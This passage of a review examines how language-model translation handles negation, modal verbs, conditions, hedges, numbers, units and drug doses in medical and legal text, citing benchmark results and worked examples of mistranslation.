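The main translation test, FLORES-minus-4, has 216 items adapted from a standard collection of translated sentences. Each item has an affirmative version and a negated version, such as "Schneider did not testify via videolink". A larger language model judged whether the main clause of each translation was negated or affirmative, as in the source. Every model preserved the negation or affirmation in at least 97% of cases when translating from English and at least 93% when translating into English.

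In a second, simpler set of sentences, an automatic count exaggerated the problem. A program searched the six models' output for negation words such as "not" and found none in 49 of 600 English translations of negated Chinese sentences, an apparent failure rate of 8.2%. Nguyen and colleagues read the 49 and found that 44 expressed the negation with a prefix or an antonym, such as "unclear" for "not clear" or "dissatisfied" for "not satisfied". That leaves at most 5 real failures, or 0.8% of the translations.

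Screening a medical dataset for missing negation words would flag sound translations as well as errors. In Tang and colleagues' Chinese-to-English results, such a screen would have flagged 65 sound rephrasings along with 23 dropped negations.

Nguyen and colleagues also investigated how the models represent negation. They took 150 pairs of sentences that differed only in a "not" and recorded the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it reads. Write h_neg,i and h_pos,i for the activations on the two sentences of pair i. The average difference is a direction d, which the researchers then added to the activations h for a new sentence:

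$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_{\text{neg},i} - h_{\text{pos},i}\right), \qquad h' = h + \alpha d$$

A positive α should make the model add a negation to its translation, and a negative α should make it remove one. Depending on the model and source language, a direction computed only from English sentences added a negation in 48–100% of cases and removed one in 77–99%. The models therefore seem to represent negation similarly across languages, which may help explain why they seldom lose it.

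As a control, the researchers added random directions of the same size. These never produced an extra negation, but for one model they removed up to 8%. This fits the earlier finding that models tend to drop negations rather than add them. The experiment doesn't explain why a model sometimes drops a "not" without interference, because the researchers only intervened on sentences the model had already translated correctly.

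Translating a negation is easier than reasoning with one. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37–71% of cases.

### Long medical text and less-resourced languages

FLORES-minus-4 tests easy negations. Its English source sentences have 6 to 30 words, and the negation is always a plain "not" in the main clause. Nguyen and colleagues excluded "never", "nothing" and prefixes such as "un-", and they discarded sentences whose negation could be ambiguous across languages. These filters left 216 of the original 1,012 sentences. The choices make sense for studying how models represent negation, but they remove many of the cases most likely to be mistranslated.

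Medical English has many negations that this test leaves out. "Strict non-weight bearing" puts the negation in a prefix, and "avoid", "contraindicated" and "free of" express it without a negation word. In the Swedish project, GPT-5.4, a much stronger model than the six above, dropped the prefix from "non-tender" and produced "tender".

Other tests of short sentences are too small to be conclusive. In *Investigating the Linguistic Performance of Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, Manakhimova, Macketanz and colleagues (2024) tested 21 English–German systems from WMT's 2024 competition on hand-picked sentences. Negation was among the easiest categories, and 10 systems translated every negation correctly. Average accuracy was 90.2%, or about 94% without one system that mostly returned empty output. But the test had only 19 negation items, so a system that fails on one negation in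 ten would still have about a 14% chance of a perfect score.

The available measurements for long medical documents don't separate negation errors from other errors. In *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026) had four leading models translate 22 medical documents into eight languages and then back into English. They compared each result with the original using LaBSE, which represents each text as a list of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. Every model averaged above 0.92 out of a maximum of 1, and Tagalog and Haitian Creole scored about as well as Spanish.

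This is good evidence that the models kept to the subject and most of the content, but poor evidence about negation. *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026) points out that deleting one word can reverse a sentence's meaning while leaving most of its wording unchanged. A single "not" affects the score of a whole document even less than the score of a sentence. The professional translations scored only 0.92 to 0.94 when a model translated them back, below the best model's 0.987, which suggests that the measure rewards literal wording as well as accuracy.

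*OpenWHO* (2025) hints that stronger models may still omit content. It compares Gemini 2.5 Flash with NLLB, a dedicated translation system, on health texts in eight languages, including Somali, Sinhala and Georgian. On average, Gemini made about 15 fewer mistranslations per language but about 4 more omissions. An automatic annotator counted these errors, and nobody has reported how many involved a negation.

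Studies of patient documents also suggest that machine translation has more problems outside the major languages. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (2025) reports many clinically important errors in Somali, Vietnamese and Chinese, though these include errors of every kind, not only negation errors.

Even tests built for smaller languages can omit negation. Rehlinger (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Linguistic Evaluation of Low-Resource Luxembourgish–English MT*, tested three models on 896 items in 12 categories, none of which was negation. GPT-5 got 80.6% of the items right and a Gemma 3 model got 57.3%. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026) describes a planned test for two Namibian languages, Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, that will label single, double and ambiguous negations. The test has no results yet.

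Individual cases show that negation errors still get into translated datasets. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes one in the Slovenian version of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models. The translation added a negation to the first of two answer options, so "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong" both became "Ni napačno, ni napačno" ("not wrong, not wrong").

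### What small failure rates add up to

Suppose that a developer translates 50,000 records and that a fifth of them contain a negation. If the translation spoils the negation in a share f of those records, the expected number of damaged records is

$$50{,}000 \times 0.2 \times f = 10{,}000\, f$$

A failure rate of 1% gives 100 damaged records, and a rate of 5% gives 500. Tang and colleagues measured a rate close to 5% for translation out of English. The 1% figure is only a reasonable guess for a good current model on plain sentences.

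Both totals could easily be too low. A fifth is the top of the range that Hossain and colleagues found for single sentences, but a response often has several sentences, so it is more likely to contain a negation. Some responses also have several negations. If each of the 10,000 records had three, and each negation failed independently at rate f, the number of records with at least one failure would be 10,000 × (1 − (1 − f)³), or about 297 at a 1% failure rate and 1,426 at 5%.

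Negation errors are unlikely to be fully independent. If the translator mishandles one construction, such as "non-" before an adjective, many of the errors could be in records that use it.

A random check of 50 records, as many as the Tetun reviewers read, would have about a 90% chance of missing all 100 damaged records and about a 60% chance of missing all 500.

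## Hedges and conditions that change in translation

When machine translation changes "may" or "if", the sentence usually still reads well but is wrong about how certain something is, who may do it, or when. A lost "not", by contrast, often leaves a sentence that looks wrong. Researchers have measured changes to hedges and conditions far less than negation errors.

### One word for possibility, permission and duty

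"May" means possibility in "The tablets may cause drowsiness" and permission in "You may drive after 24 hours". "Must" can impose a duty ("You must fast overnight") or draw a conclusion ("He must have missed a dose"), and "should" can give advice or make a forecast. Linguists call modal verbs epistemic when they express likelihood and deontic when they express duty or permission. *The Deontic Gap* (2026), which compares how people and language models use deontic modals, explains that writers rely on them to distinguish what is required, recommended, expected or merely permitted.

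English readers work out the sense from context. A translator may have to pick a different verb for each sense, as in German:

| English | Sense | Usual German verb |
|---|---|---|
| The tablets may cause drowsiness | Possibility | können |
| You may drive after 24 hours | Permission | dürfen |
| You must not drive | Prohibition | dürfen nicht |
| You need not fast | No duty | müssen nicht |

The German "müssen nicht" means "need not", though it looks like "must not". A word-for-word translation of "You must not drive" into German would therefore tell patients that they don't have to drive.

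"May not" can be ambiguous in clinical text. "Patients may not eat before surgery" is a prohibition, while "Patients may not eat much after surgery" is a prediction. A translator who confused the two could turn a statement about ordinary loss of appetite into an order to eat little.

Modal verbs are more regular in contracts. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of how language models reason about legal text, gives its annotators fixed readings: "shall" and "must" create an obligation, "may" gives permission, and "may not" is a prohibition. Under these rules, if a company must disclose information to its affiliates, it also may do so, but permission never entails a duty. If a translation changes "must disclose" to "may disclose", the company becomes free to refuse, yet the new clause still follows from the original. A program that tests only whether the translation follows from the original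 would therefore miss the error. To catch it, the program would also have to test whether the original follows from the translation. *AI Literacy for Legal Translation* (2026) warns that even minor shifts in meaning can alter rights and obligations and end in litigation.

Modal verbs such as "must" also affect whether language models class a sentence as an obligation. In *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025), most models classed fewer than 20% of a set of sentences about everyday morality as obligations when the sentences had no modal. Adding one raised the share, and stronger modals tended to raise it more. If translation changes "should" to "must" in a record, a model that reads it could therefore treat advice as a rule.

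### Conditions in logical form

A stands for an action, C for a condition, ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then". The instructions in the table are invented.

| Instruction | Logical form | Mistranslation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a second tablet only if the fever returns | A → C | "only if" becomes "if": C → A | Nothing rules out a second tablet for a patient without a fever |
| Take the tablets unless you feel dizzy | ¬C → A | "unless" becomes "if": C → A | Dizzy patients should now take the tablets, and the others have no instruction |
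| Do not drive until the dizziness has passed | ¬A at all times before C | "until" becomes "once": ¬A at all times after C | The ban starts when it should end |
| Eat before you take the tablet | C earlier than A | "before" becomes "after": A earlier than C | Patients take the tablet on an empty stomach |

Losing "only" is often the mildest of these errors, because many people read "if" as "only if" anyway. A parent told to give a second tablet if the fever returns will probably not give one if it doesn't. Contracts leave less room for that assumption. In one example from *Know Your Limits*, only the service provider may terminate the agreement, which contradicts the claim that either party may. Without "only", the clause would leave open whether the client may terminate it too.

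A translator can also keep "only" but put it in the wrong place. "Take one tablet only if the pain continues" limits when the patient takes a tablet, while "Take only one tablet if the pain continues" limits how many.

The leaflet for the invented medicine had the sentence "Do not exceed 20 mg in 24 hours unless your doctor tells you to". Let E mean that the patient exceeds 20 mg, and D that the doctor has told the patient to do so. If "unless" becomes "if", the rule changes as follows:

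$$\text{English: } \neg D \rightarrow \neg E \qquad\qquad \text{Translation: } D \rightarrow \neg E$$

The English version sets a limit for patients who haven't spoken to a doctor, but the translation doesn't. The English also allows a patient to take 30 mg if a doctor has prescribed it, while the translation forbids this. Some readers will look for a more sensible meaning, such as "if your doctor has told you about this limit". Even that reading sets no limit for patients without a doctor's advice, who probably depend on the leaflet most.

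Languages also differ in how they combine conditions with negation. Hossain and colleagues give a Spanish sentence with "no … hasta que" ("not … until") that can become either "The thief was not worried until the police arrived" or "The thief only worried when the police arrived". Both translations are correct, but only the first contains "not". Russian usually forms "until" from a word for "while" plus a negative, so a correct Russian translation can have a negation that the English lacks. These differences can also cause false alarms in a program that counts negation words.

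### Modals and conditions in the DFKI test suite

Some of the most detailed figures come from a test suite maintained by the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). *Fine-grained evaluation of German-English Machine Translation based on a Test Suite* (2019) explains that linguists and translators write or choose each sentence to test one phenomenon. At that time, 88% of the German–English suite concerned verbs. Software scores many of the translations by matching them against handwritten patterns of right and wrong answers, and linguists judge the rest.

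The small set of English–German negation items from WMT's 2024 competition belongs to the same suite. Manakhimova and colleagues also report these scores for modals and clauses:

| Phenomenon | Items | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Average of 21 systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modal verbs | 294 | 98.6% | 99.0% | 89.2% |
| Negated modal verbs | 288 | 95.8% | 98.3% | 87.9% |
| Conditionals | 19 | 94.7% | 94.7% | 83.7% |
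| Subordinate clauses | 148 | 98.0% | 99.3% | 88.1% |
| Focus particles (words like "only") | 23 | 95.7% | 95.7% | 89.9% |

A few very weak systems lower the averages. The good systems rarely failed on plain modals but failed more often on negated ones. GPT-4 failed 4 plain items and 12 negated ones, while Command R+ failed 3 and 22. Of the 21 systems, 17 scored lower on negated modals. Confusion over "müssen nicht" may explain part of the gap, although the suite has no separate score for "must not".

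The linguists also failed translations with a grave error elsewhere in the sentence, so a fail doesn't prove that the modal was wrong. A pass on a short test sentence also doesn't show that a system would choose the right sense of "may" in a long clinical answer.

The evidence on conditions is weaker. No system translated all 19 conditionals correctly, and 11 systems missed exactly one, which may have been the same difficult item each time. The suite classifies conditionals under verb tense, aspect and mood, so these items probably test verb forms at least as much as who should act. It has no separate score for "unless", "only if" or "until", and only six items for adverbial clauses, which include "if" and "until" clauses.

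More recent systems did well on a smaller English–Russian test. Manakhimova, Kulinovskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Evaluation of English-Russian MT in 2025*, applied stricter rules to ten leading systems, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4. Eight passed all 12 conditionals, and the other two missed one each. The systems averaged 94.3% on 49 subordinate-clause items and 77.5% on focus particles, though the focus-particle score is based on only four sentences. The researchers report no separate score for modal verbs, but they list confusion over "would" and "could" as expressions of likelihood among the remaining faults.

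A proper test of exceptions would need a few hundred sentences containing "unless", "only if" or "until". It need not cost much, because the WMT26 (2026) rules explicitly allow researchers to create and grade test suites with language models.

### Hedging in medical and legal translations

French scientific writing tends to be more assertive than English, and translators often follow the French convention. Martikainen (2019), in *Post-Editing Neural MT in Medical LSP*, studied 109 abstracts and summaries of Cochrane reviews, which pool the evidence on a medical question. DeepL had translated them from English into French, and master's students had corrected the translations.

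Small changes in translation can weaken a hedge. Translating "may be effective" with the indicative "peut" loses some of the doubt that the conditional "pourrait" would keep. A medical expert who had reviewed earlier translations insisted on "pourrait" and never "peut". A strong French negative such as "aucun" can also lead readers to misread "We found no evidence of a benefit" as "We found evidence of no benefit".

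Martikainen found that DeepL's wording was in some cases markedly firmer than the English, and that the students mostly left it unchanged. Professional human translation may not be a safe standard either. In Martikainen's earlier comparison, such shifts made up 51% of the distortions in human translations and 37% of those in corrected output from an older type of MT. These are shares of all distortions, so they don't measure how often a given hedge changed.

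Translations from Chinese show a similar pattern. *Interactional metadiscourse in translated and non-translated medical research article abstracts* (2025) reports significantly fewer hedges in English abstracts translated from Chinese medical journals than in abstracts from leading English-language journals. But the two sets of abstracts came from different papers, and the Chinese originals may have had fewer hedges to begin with.

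*Evaluating the translation of deontic and epistemic modal expressions in legal texts* (Su, Kwok and Liu, 2026) compared GPT-4's translations of 50 Hong Kong judgments with human ones. GPT-4 kept the basic pattern of modal use, but it changed the type, strength or orientation of modal expressions more often than the human translators did, and its choices were less varied. A shift can be harmless, or necessary in the other language, so the frequency of shifts is not an error rate. GPT-4 is also an old model now.

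### Why the evidence is thinner than for negation

Researchers have counted negation errors in several languages, but there seems to be no comparable count of how often "may" becomes "will", or "unless" becomes "if", in translated medical text.

Changed hedges are difficult to judge because they are seldom plainly wrong. For example, "peut" is a good dictionary translation of "may". Martikainen asked 147 people to compare firmer French translations with more faithful versions. Of these, 69% found the firmer version more affirmative, 12% saw no difference, and 9% found the faithful version more affirmative. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), annotators who rated the strength of expressions such as "I think" reached only moderate agreement in every language. Specia's guidelines for WMT leave annotators to judge most changed hedges for themselves.

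Another problem for automatic checks is that hedges have no fixed wording. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) lists 42 hedging phrases that each appeared more than ten times in one collection of reports. A checker would need such a list for each language, and would still miss doubt that writers express in other ways.

*Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (2021) found a correlation of 0.55 between the number of hedges in a sentence and how certain people judged it to be, which leaves about 70% of the variation unexplained. One sentence expressed strong doubt without any hedge words by calling for further research into whether a relationship was causal. SciBERT, a language model for scientific text, did only somewhat better after training on the task, with a correlation of 0.63.

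### Whether a lost hedge matters less than a lost negation

A developer with limited time might reasonably look for lost negations first, since a reversed statement sounds worse than an overconfident one. For the leaflet's side-effect warning, this is mostly right. If "may cause drowsiness" becomes "will cause drowsiness", most patients will take more care than they need to, though some might refuse a useful medicine or stop trusting the leaflet when they don't feel drowsy. But if it becomes "does not cause drowsiness", a patient might fall asleep while driving.

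Dropping a hedge from a translated diagnosis can change a patient's treatment. If a radiologist writes "No definite fracture", the image doesn't settle the matter. If the translation drops "definite", the reader learns that there is no fracture and may send the patient home without another scan. This would do the same harm as a negation error that turned "possible fracture" into "no fracture". Similarly, if "possible tumour" becomes "tumour", a patient may be treated for a disease that nobody has confirmed.

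Small changes to a statement about harm can also affect readers when the translation keeps the hedge. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* describes parallel trials in the United States and Norway. One English summary explained that glasses probably do not cause important harms, such as a serious fall due to reduced vision. The Norwegian version left out the reduced vision but kept "probably", so a search for missing hedges would not have flagged it. About twice as many American as Norwegian participants correctly understood how uncertain the evidence on harm was. The researchers think the translation is the most likely reason, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

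The total harm from translation errors depends on how many survive checking as well as how much harm each one does. If, for illustration, a lost hedge did a tenth of the harm of a lost negation, ten lost hedges would do as much harm as one lost negation. Lost hedges are harder to notice, and they may also be more regular. Martikainen treats translation errors as essentially random, but the firmer French wording as a systematic bias, because it follows from a convention of the language. The same change could therefore recur wherever the English text in a dataset has "may".

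## Numbers, units and dosages

Numerical errors are easier to count than lost hedges, because a translated dose is either right or wrong, while whether "peut" is too firm for "may" is a matter of judgement. Researchers have tested translation systems for numerical errors since at least 2021. Nine models tested on Chinese and English got about 20% of large-number words such as "million" wrong, but only about 1% of decimals. There seem to be no comparable counts for doses or drug names, so the evidence on prescriptions consists mostly of single cases.

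Machine translation can get a quantity wrong in at least seven ways. The examples for commas, rounding and frequency are invented, and the others come from published studies.

| What goes wrong | English source | Translation, put back into English | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A digit disappears | 1000009 people | 100009 people | Ten times too low |
| Decimal comma and point confused | 1,000 mg | "1,000 mg", unchanged in a German text | Reads as 1 mg |
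| Large-number word misconverted | 7.415 million cases | 741,500 cases | Ten times too low |
| Unit swapped, number kept | 5 pounds | 5 kilograms | 2.2 times too high |
| Unit converted, then rounded | 5 pounds | 2 kilograms | 12% too low |
| Frequency or abbreviation misread | One tablet b.i.d. (twice a day) | One tablet a day | Half the dose |
| Drug name lost | Amoxicillin 500 mg twice daily | 500 mg twice daily | A correct dose of nothing in particular |

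### Digits and tokens

Copying a number during translation can be hard for a language model because it doesn't receive the number as a quantity. A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, and many tokenizers base the splits on which strings were most frequent in their training text. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of 12345, which may be a single token, while 12346 becomes "123" and "46". The model then receives quite different inputs for two nearly equal numbers.

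Some tokenizers split numbers more regularly. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen and the early Llama models give each digit its own token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of one to three digits. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) shows that Llama 3.1 groups digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". A person would group them from the right, as 1, 000 and 000. If the model leaves out the final "0" token, the number shrinks tenfold.

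Most of the evidence that splitting numbers into tokens causes errors comes from arithmetic rather than translation. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) links some of GPT-5's mistakes, where it misaligned the digits of two numbers, to tokens of uneven length. But models with single-digit tokens tended to make more of these mistakes overall, so splitting every number into single digits does not solve the problem.

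Long numbers with repeated digits are especially prone to translation errors. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *As Easy as 1, 2, 3*, gave several systems an English sentence about 1000009 infections a day. One commercial system wrote 100009 in its Chinese translation, and a research system wrote 10009. Languages whose scripts have their own digits, such as Nepali, add another step. With Nepali, a commercial system turned 670 confirmed cases into 70700. Doses rarely have seven digits, so errors like these probably affect case numbers and cell counts more than doses.

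### Commas, points and counting words

English writes 1,234.5 where German writes 1.234,5, so a translator has to swap both marks. Two commercial systems that Wang and colleagues tested swapped only the comma in "9,756.001 miles", producing "9.756.001 Meilen", or nearly ten million miles. In the other direction, a flight of "85,619 Stunden", or about 86 hours, became "85,619 hours", or almost ten years. Wang and colleagues suspect that the systems had seen too few examples of such numbers in training.

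Confusing decimal and thousands separators is most dangerous when exactly three digits follow the separator. A German reader will understand "2.5 mg" as two and a half milligrams, because nobody puts a thousands separator before a single digit. But "1,000 mg" can be read either way, and by German convention it means one milligram, written to three decimal places.

Models may have less trouble reading an unfamiliar number format than converting it. In *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026), most models could do arithmetic with numbers in several formats, although they were generally less accurate with the less familiar ones.

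Large-number words need actual arithmetic. Chinese counts in units of ten thousand (*wan*) and a hundred million (*yi*), so an English "million" has no single equivalent. Indian languages use the lakh (100,000) and the crore (10 million). Some penicillin injections contain 2.4 million units, which a translator would have to convert like this:

$$2.4 \text{ million} = \frac{2{,}400{,}000}{10{,}000} \text{ wan} = 240 \text{ wan} \qquad\qquad 2.4 \text{ million} = \frac{2{,}400{,}000}{100{,}000} \text{ lakh} = 24 \text{ lakh}$$

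The system must change the number word and move the decimal point by the right number of places. A research system that Wang and colleagues tested changed the word but moved the point one place instead of two, so 7.415 million cases became 74.15 *wan* instead of 741.5 *wan*. The same error would reduce the penicillin dose to a tenth.

The best model in *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) converted 99% of large-number words correctly from Chinese to English, so the paper's claim that language models learn patterns in text and can't really convert units is too sweeping. (This is a different group from the Tang and colleagues who studied negation.) But weaker models did seem to lack more than the conversion rules, since adding those rules to the prompt improved Llama 3.1 8B only from 74.3% to 76.8% on translation into Chinese.

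### Swapped and converted units

Human translators often convert units to those used in the reader's country. *XOR QA* (2020), a multilingual question-answering dataset, told translators to use metric units by default and to convert a height of 5'3" to 160 cm. Other translators keep the original unit. Translation systems learn from both kinds of translation, in which English "miles" is sometimes paired with "Meilen" and sometimes with "km" and a different number. Replacing the word is easy to learn because it is the same every time, but the new number depends on the distance.

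Dinu, Mathur and colleagues (2020), in *Joint translation and unit conversion for end-to-end localization*, showed that a translation system can learn to change the unit without learning to convert the number correctly. They trained an English–German system on 2.2 million ordinary sentence pairs, plus 100,000 bare conversions each for distance and temperature, such as "521 miles" with "839 km". In full sentences, the system wrote "km" and "C" as if it had converted the quantities, but at most 3.4% of its conversions were correct. Adding 5,000 sentences with correct conversions for each unit raised accuracy to 48–69%. The bare examples had taught the system to convert quantities on their own, but it needed examples in context to convert them within sentences.

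Language models are trained on far more text than this small system, but they also seem to work best in familiar units. *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (2025) reports that seven open models averaged 62.5% on questions about fiscal data in US dollars, 53.1% in euros and only 1.3% in Uzbek som. These results are for currencies, but a similar weakness could affect units of weight or volume that are rare in the training data.

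The case of 5 pounds and 5 kilograms comes from Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*, who found it in a patient's instructions about when to alert the doctor. Suppose the instruction is to call after gaining 5 pounds, which can be a sign that the body is retaining fluid. The mistranslated threshold is

$$5 \text{ kg} \times 2.2046 \text{ lb/kg} \approx 11 \text{ lb}$$

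If a translation changes "5 pounds" to "5 kilograms" in an instruction to call after gaining weight, a patient gaining a pound a day will call on day 11 instead of day 5. At any steady rate of gain, the patient waits about 2.2 times as long as they should. The translated instruction doesn't look wrong, because 5 kilograms is as ordinary a figure as 5 pounds.

The correct figure is 2.27 kg, which few people would write in a leaflet. Rounding to 2 kg makes the warning apply slightly earlier, at 4.4 pounds, and rounding to 2.5 kg makes it apply slightly later, at 5.5 pounds. Either is far better than the swap. Dinu and colleagues point out that rounding can be more faithful than exact conversion, since "approximately 500 miles" should become about 800 km, not about 804. An exact dose leaves less room for rounding, particularly if a later step multiplies the rounded figure.

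A translation system can also make errors by converting a change in temperature as if it were a temperature. The formula for converting Fahrenheit to Celsius subtracts 32 and then multiplies by 5/9, so a fever of 101°F is 38.3°C. A change in temperature needs only the multiplication, so a rise of 2°F is a rise of 1.1°C. A system that applied the whole formula to that rise would report about −17°C.

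### Doses, abbreviations and drug names

A dose of 0.5 mg that becomes 5 mg is a tenfold overdose:

$$\frac{5 \text{ mg}}{0.5 \text{ mg}} = 10$$

If a translation changes 0.5 mg to 5 mg, a patient on a twice-daily schedule takes 10 mg a day instead of 1 mg. The translation may have lost the tokens for the zero and the decimal point, or only the point if the English source has ".5 mg". Whether anyone notices depends on the medicine the patient has. A patient with 0.5 mg tablets would have to swallow ten at once and might well ask why. The error may go unnoticed if the patient has 5 mg tablets and takes just one, or if a parent measures 5 ml of a syrup instead of 0.5 ml, which fills an ordinary teaspoon.

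A translation can have every digit right and still give the wrong daily dose if the system mistranslates how often to take the medicine. Prescribers use abbreviations such as "b.i.d." for twice a day and "q.i.d." for four times a day, so a single wrong letter doubles or halves the dose. Some abbreviations are ambiguous even to people, such as "OD", which can mean "once daily" or "right eye". A system trained on few prescriptions in the target language has little evidence for choosing the right translation.

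There is little evidence on abbreviations. A summary in the New England Journal of Medicine describes a study of emergency-department instructions translated with Google Translate. In many of the mistranslated sentences, the original English was inaccurate or oddly phrased, or it contained abbreviations. That fits the explanation above, but it doesn't show how many errors the abbreviations caused or how many of those errors changed a dosing frequency.

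In another sentence from Nigatu and colleagues, the Amharic translation kept "500mg", "twice daily" and "7 days" but dropped "amoxicillin". A program that compared only the numbers would miss this error. The researchers think that a shortage of medical text in Amharic and Tigrinya could explain such errors with medical terms.

Grammar can also make drug names harder to handle. Polish changes the endings of medicine names depending on their role in the sentence. *Balancing Natural Language Processing Accuracy and Normalisation in Extracting Medical Insights* (2025) tested how well language models could pick out facts from Polish clinical notes before and after translation into English. After translation, the average score for drug names rose from 0.609 to 0.740 for a Gemma model and from 0.858 to 0.887 for Llama 3, so the translation must have preserved most of the names. Translating English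 records into Polish is harder, since the system must produce the right ending each time.

The same study shows that counting errors can mislead if their size is ignored. In one doctor's notes, the models seemed to extract wrong ages less often after translation, but their mistakes were larger. Llama's average error rose from about 0.2 to 3.4 years.

### Error rates in tests

Wang and colleagues wrote sentences with a gap for a number and filled the gap with random numbers in 25 formats. A translation passed if its number was exactly right, whether in digits or in words. They tested two commercial systems and a set of research models on translation between English and German, Chinese, Tamil and Nepali. Averaged over the systems, the pass rates were:

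- Whole numbers: 92.4%
- Decimals: 86.3%
- Numbers with separators: 82.2%
- Numbers written as words: 70.8%

In one failure with a number written in words, "two hundred and two kg" became 220 kg in Chinese. Pass rates varied even more between languages than between number formats. English to Tamil passed 99.6% of the time and English to Nepali 40.8%. Both languages have relatively little training data, so a lack of data can't fully explain the gap. The systems tested are now more than five years old, and random strings of digits are harder to translate than most numbers in real text.

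Tang and colleagues used sentences from real business documents instead. They sorted the numbers into ten types, listed every acceptable translation of each number by hand, and tested nine models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2. The table shows the average pass rates for six of the types.

| Type of number | Items, English to Chinese | Pass rate | Items, Chinese to English | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
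| Large-number words | 693 | 81.9% | 197 | 78.0% |
| Ranges ("300 to 500") | 165 | 90.9% | 413 | 89.4% |
| Decimals | 252 | 98.8% | 252 | 99.2% |
| Fractions | 45 | 92.0% | 23 | 81.1% |
| Ratios | 36 | 88.5% | 51 | 96.9% |
| Negative numbers | 83 | 94.4% | 41 | 93.7% |

BLOOMZ lowers the figure for large-number words translated from Chinese. It passed only 11.1% of them, while the other eight models averaged 86.4%. Larger models were not always more accurate. Llama 3.1 70B did better than the 8B version on large-number words translated into Chinese but worse on those translated into English. Some mistranslations reversed a fraction, turning "five out of six unsafe signals" into six out of five.

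The high score for decimals is only partly reassuring about doses such as 0.5 mg. Chinese and English both use a decimal point, so the models could simply copy it. The result is not evidence about Swedish, German or other languages that use a decimal comma. Dose ranges such as "5 to 10 mg" may be a greater worry because about one range in ten failed, although some of those failures could be unlisted wordings rather than wrong numbers.

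Kaye (2026), in *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations*, tested how models handle the comma in numbers when translating between English and German. The test used 700 sentences from the European Parliament, news commentary and the European Medicines Agency, and covered both directions. Each number, date or time could earn one point for the right value and one for the right format. Qwen3-4B, the best of five small open models, scored 92.2% on numbers into German and 87.9% into English when given a plain request to translate. Two SalamandraTA models, built for translation, scored between 22.0% and 43.1%.

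The SalamandraTA models often wrote dates out in words, which earned no points even when the value was right. Kaye's example is "17/02/2014" translated as "seventeenth February two thousand twenty four". The paper describes this value as correct, but the year as printed is ten years out, which may be a typing error. Other failures plainly changed the meaning. Some translations turned "14 Uhr" (2 pm) into 2:30 pm, and some left the day out of a date, which would be a serious fault in an appointment letter.

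Explaining the German and English conventions in the prompt raised the average over all models and tests slightly, from 50.3% to 53.3%. The models seem to have already known most of the rules but applied them unreliably.

Newer and larger models do much better on ordinary sentences. Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivar*, adapted 200 Chinese sentences to each of several countries, changing the names, places and other local details. A bilingual reader then looked for errors in ten models' English translations. With 2,000 translations per country, the number and unit errors work out as follows:

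- Set in the United States: 5 errors (0.25%)
- Set in China: 14 errors (0.7%)
- Set in the United Kingdom: 22 errors (1.1%)

The difficult cases included the *jin*, a Chinese unit of weight, and British pounds, as weight and as money. The three largest models accounted for only 4 of the 41 errors. But the researchers left out sentences full of numbers and sentences about medicine, so dosing instructions would probably produce more errors per sentence.

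Some recent datasets label numerical errors without measuring how often they occur. For *SynCED-EnDe 2025*, Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2025) had GPT-4o insert a wrong number, unit, date or time into a tenth of the 1,000 test translations.

### Correct conversions that break a record

When translating an English leaflet, a Swedish translator can correctly change a patient's weight from 154 pounds to 70 kilograms, which Swedish readers will understand better. The same conversion can damage a training record if the translator makes it in only one place.

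Suppose that an invented record asks how much medicine a 154-pound patient needs at 2 mg per kilogram. The response explains that you divide the weight by 2.2 to get kilograms and then multiply by 2 mg:

$$\frac{154}{2.2} \times 2 \text{ mg} = 140 \text{ mg}$$

The translator changes the question to 70 kilograms but leaves the response as it is. The final answer, 140 mg, is still right, so a filter that compares only final answers will keep the record. The explanation now starts from a number that is no longer in the question. It also tells the reader to divide a weight by 2.2 when the weight is already in kilograms. A model that learned this step and applied it to the next 70-kilogram patient would get

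$$\frac{70}{2.2} \times 2 \text{ mg} \approx 64 \text{ mg}$$

which is less than half the right dose. Researchers have not shown that fine-tuned models pick up this particular error, but the training loss rewards a model for reproducing the faulty explanation.

Such a mismatch is more likely when a developer translates the question and response separately, but translating them together doesn't rule it out. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* describes a law question translated into Danish in which a "200-acre tract" became 200 acres in one place and 200 hectares, an area about 2.5 times as large, in another. Feet have also become metres in a translated maths test.

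Some developers avoid the problem by forbidding unit conversion. The translation prompt for *PISA-Bench* (2025), a set of school exam questions with pictures, requires the model to keep miles, pounds and Fahrenheit, and even to write 3.5 rather than 3,5, so that the text still matches the images. Molavi and colleagues also banned unit conversion in their Swedish test questions. This keeps each record consistent but produces text that no local doctor would write. A model trained on such records might answer Swedish patients in pounds and Fahrenheit, which they would then have to convert themselves.

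## What clinical studies find when instructions are machine-translated

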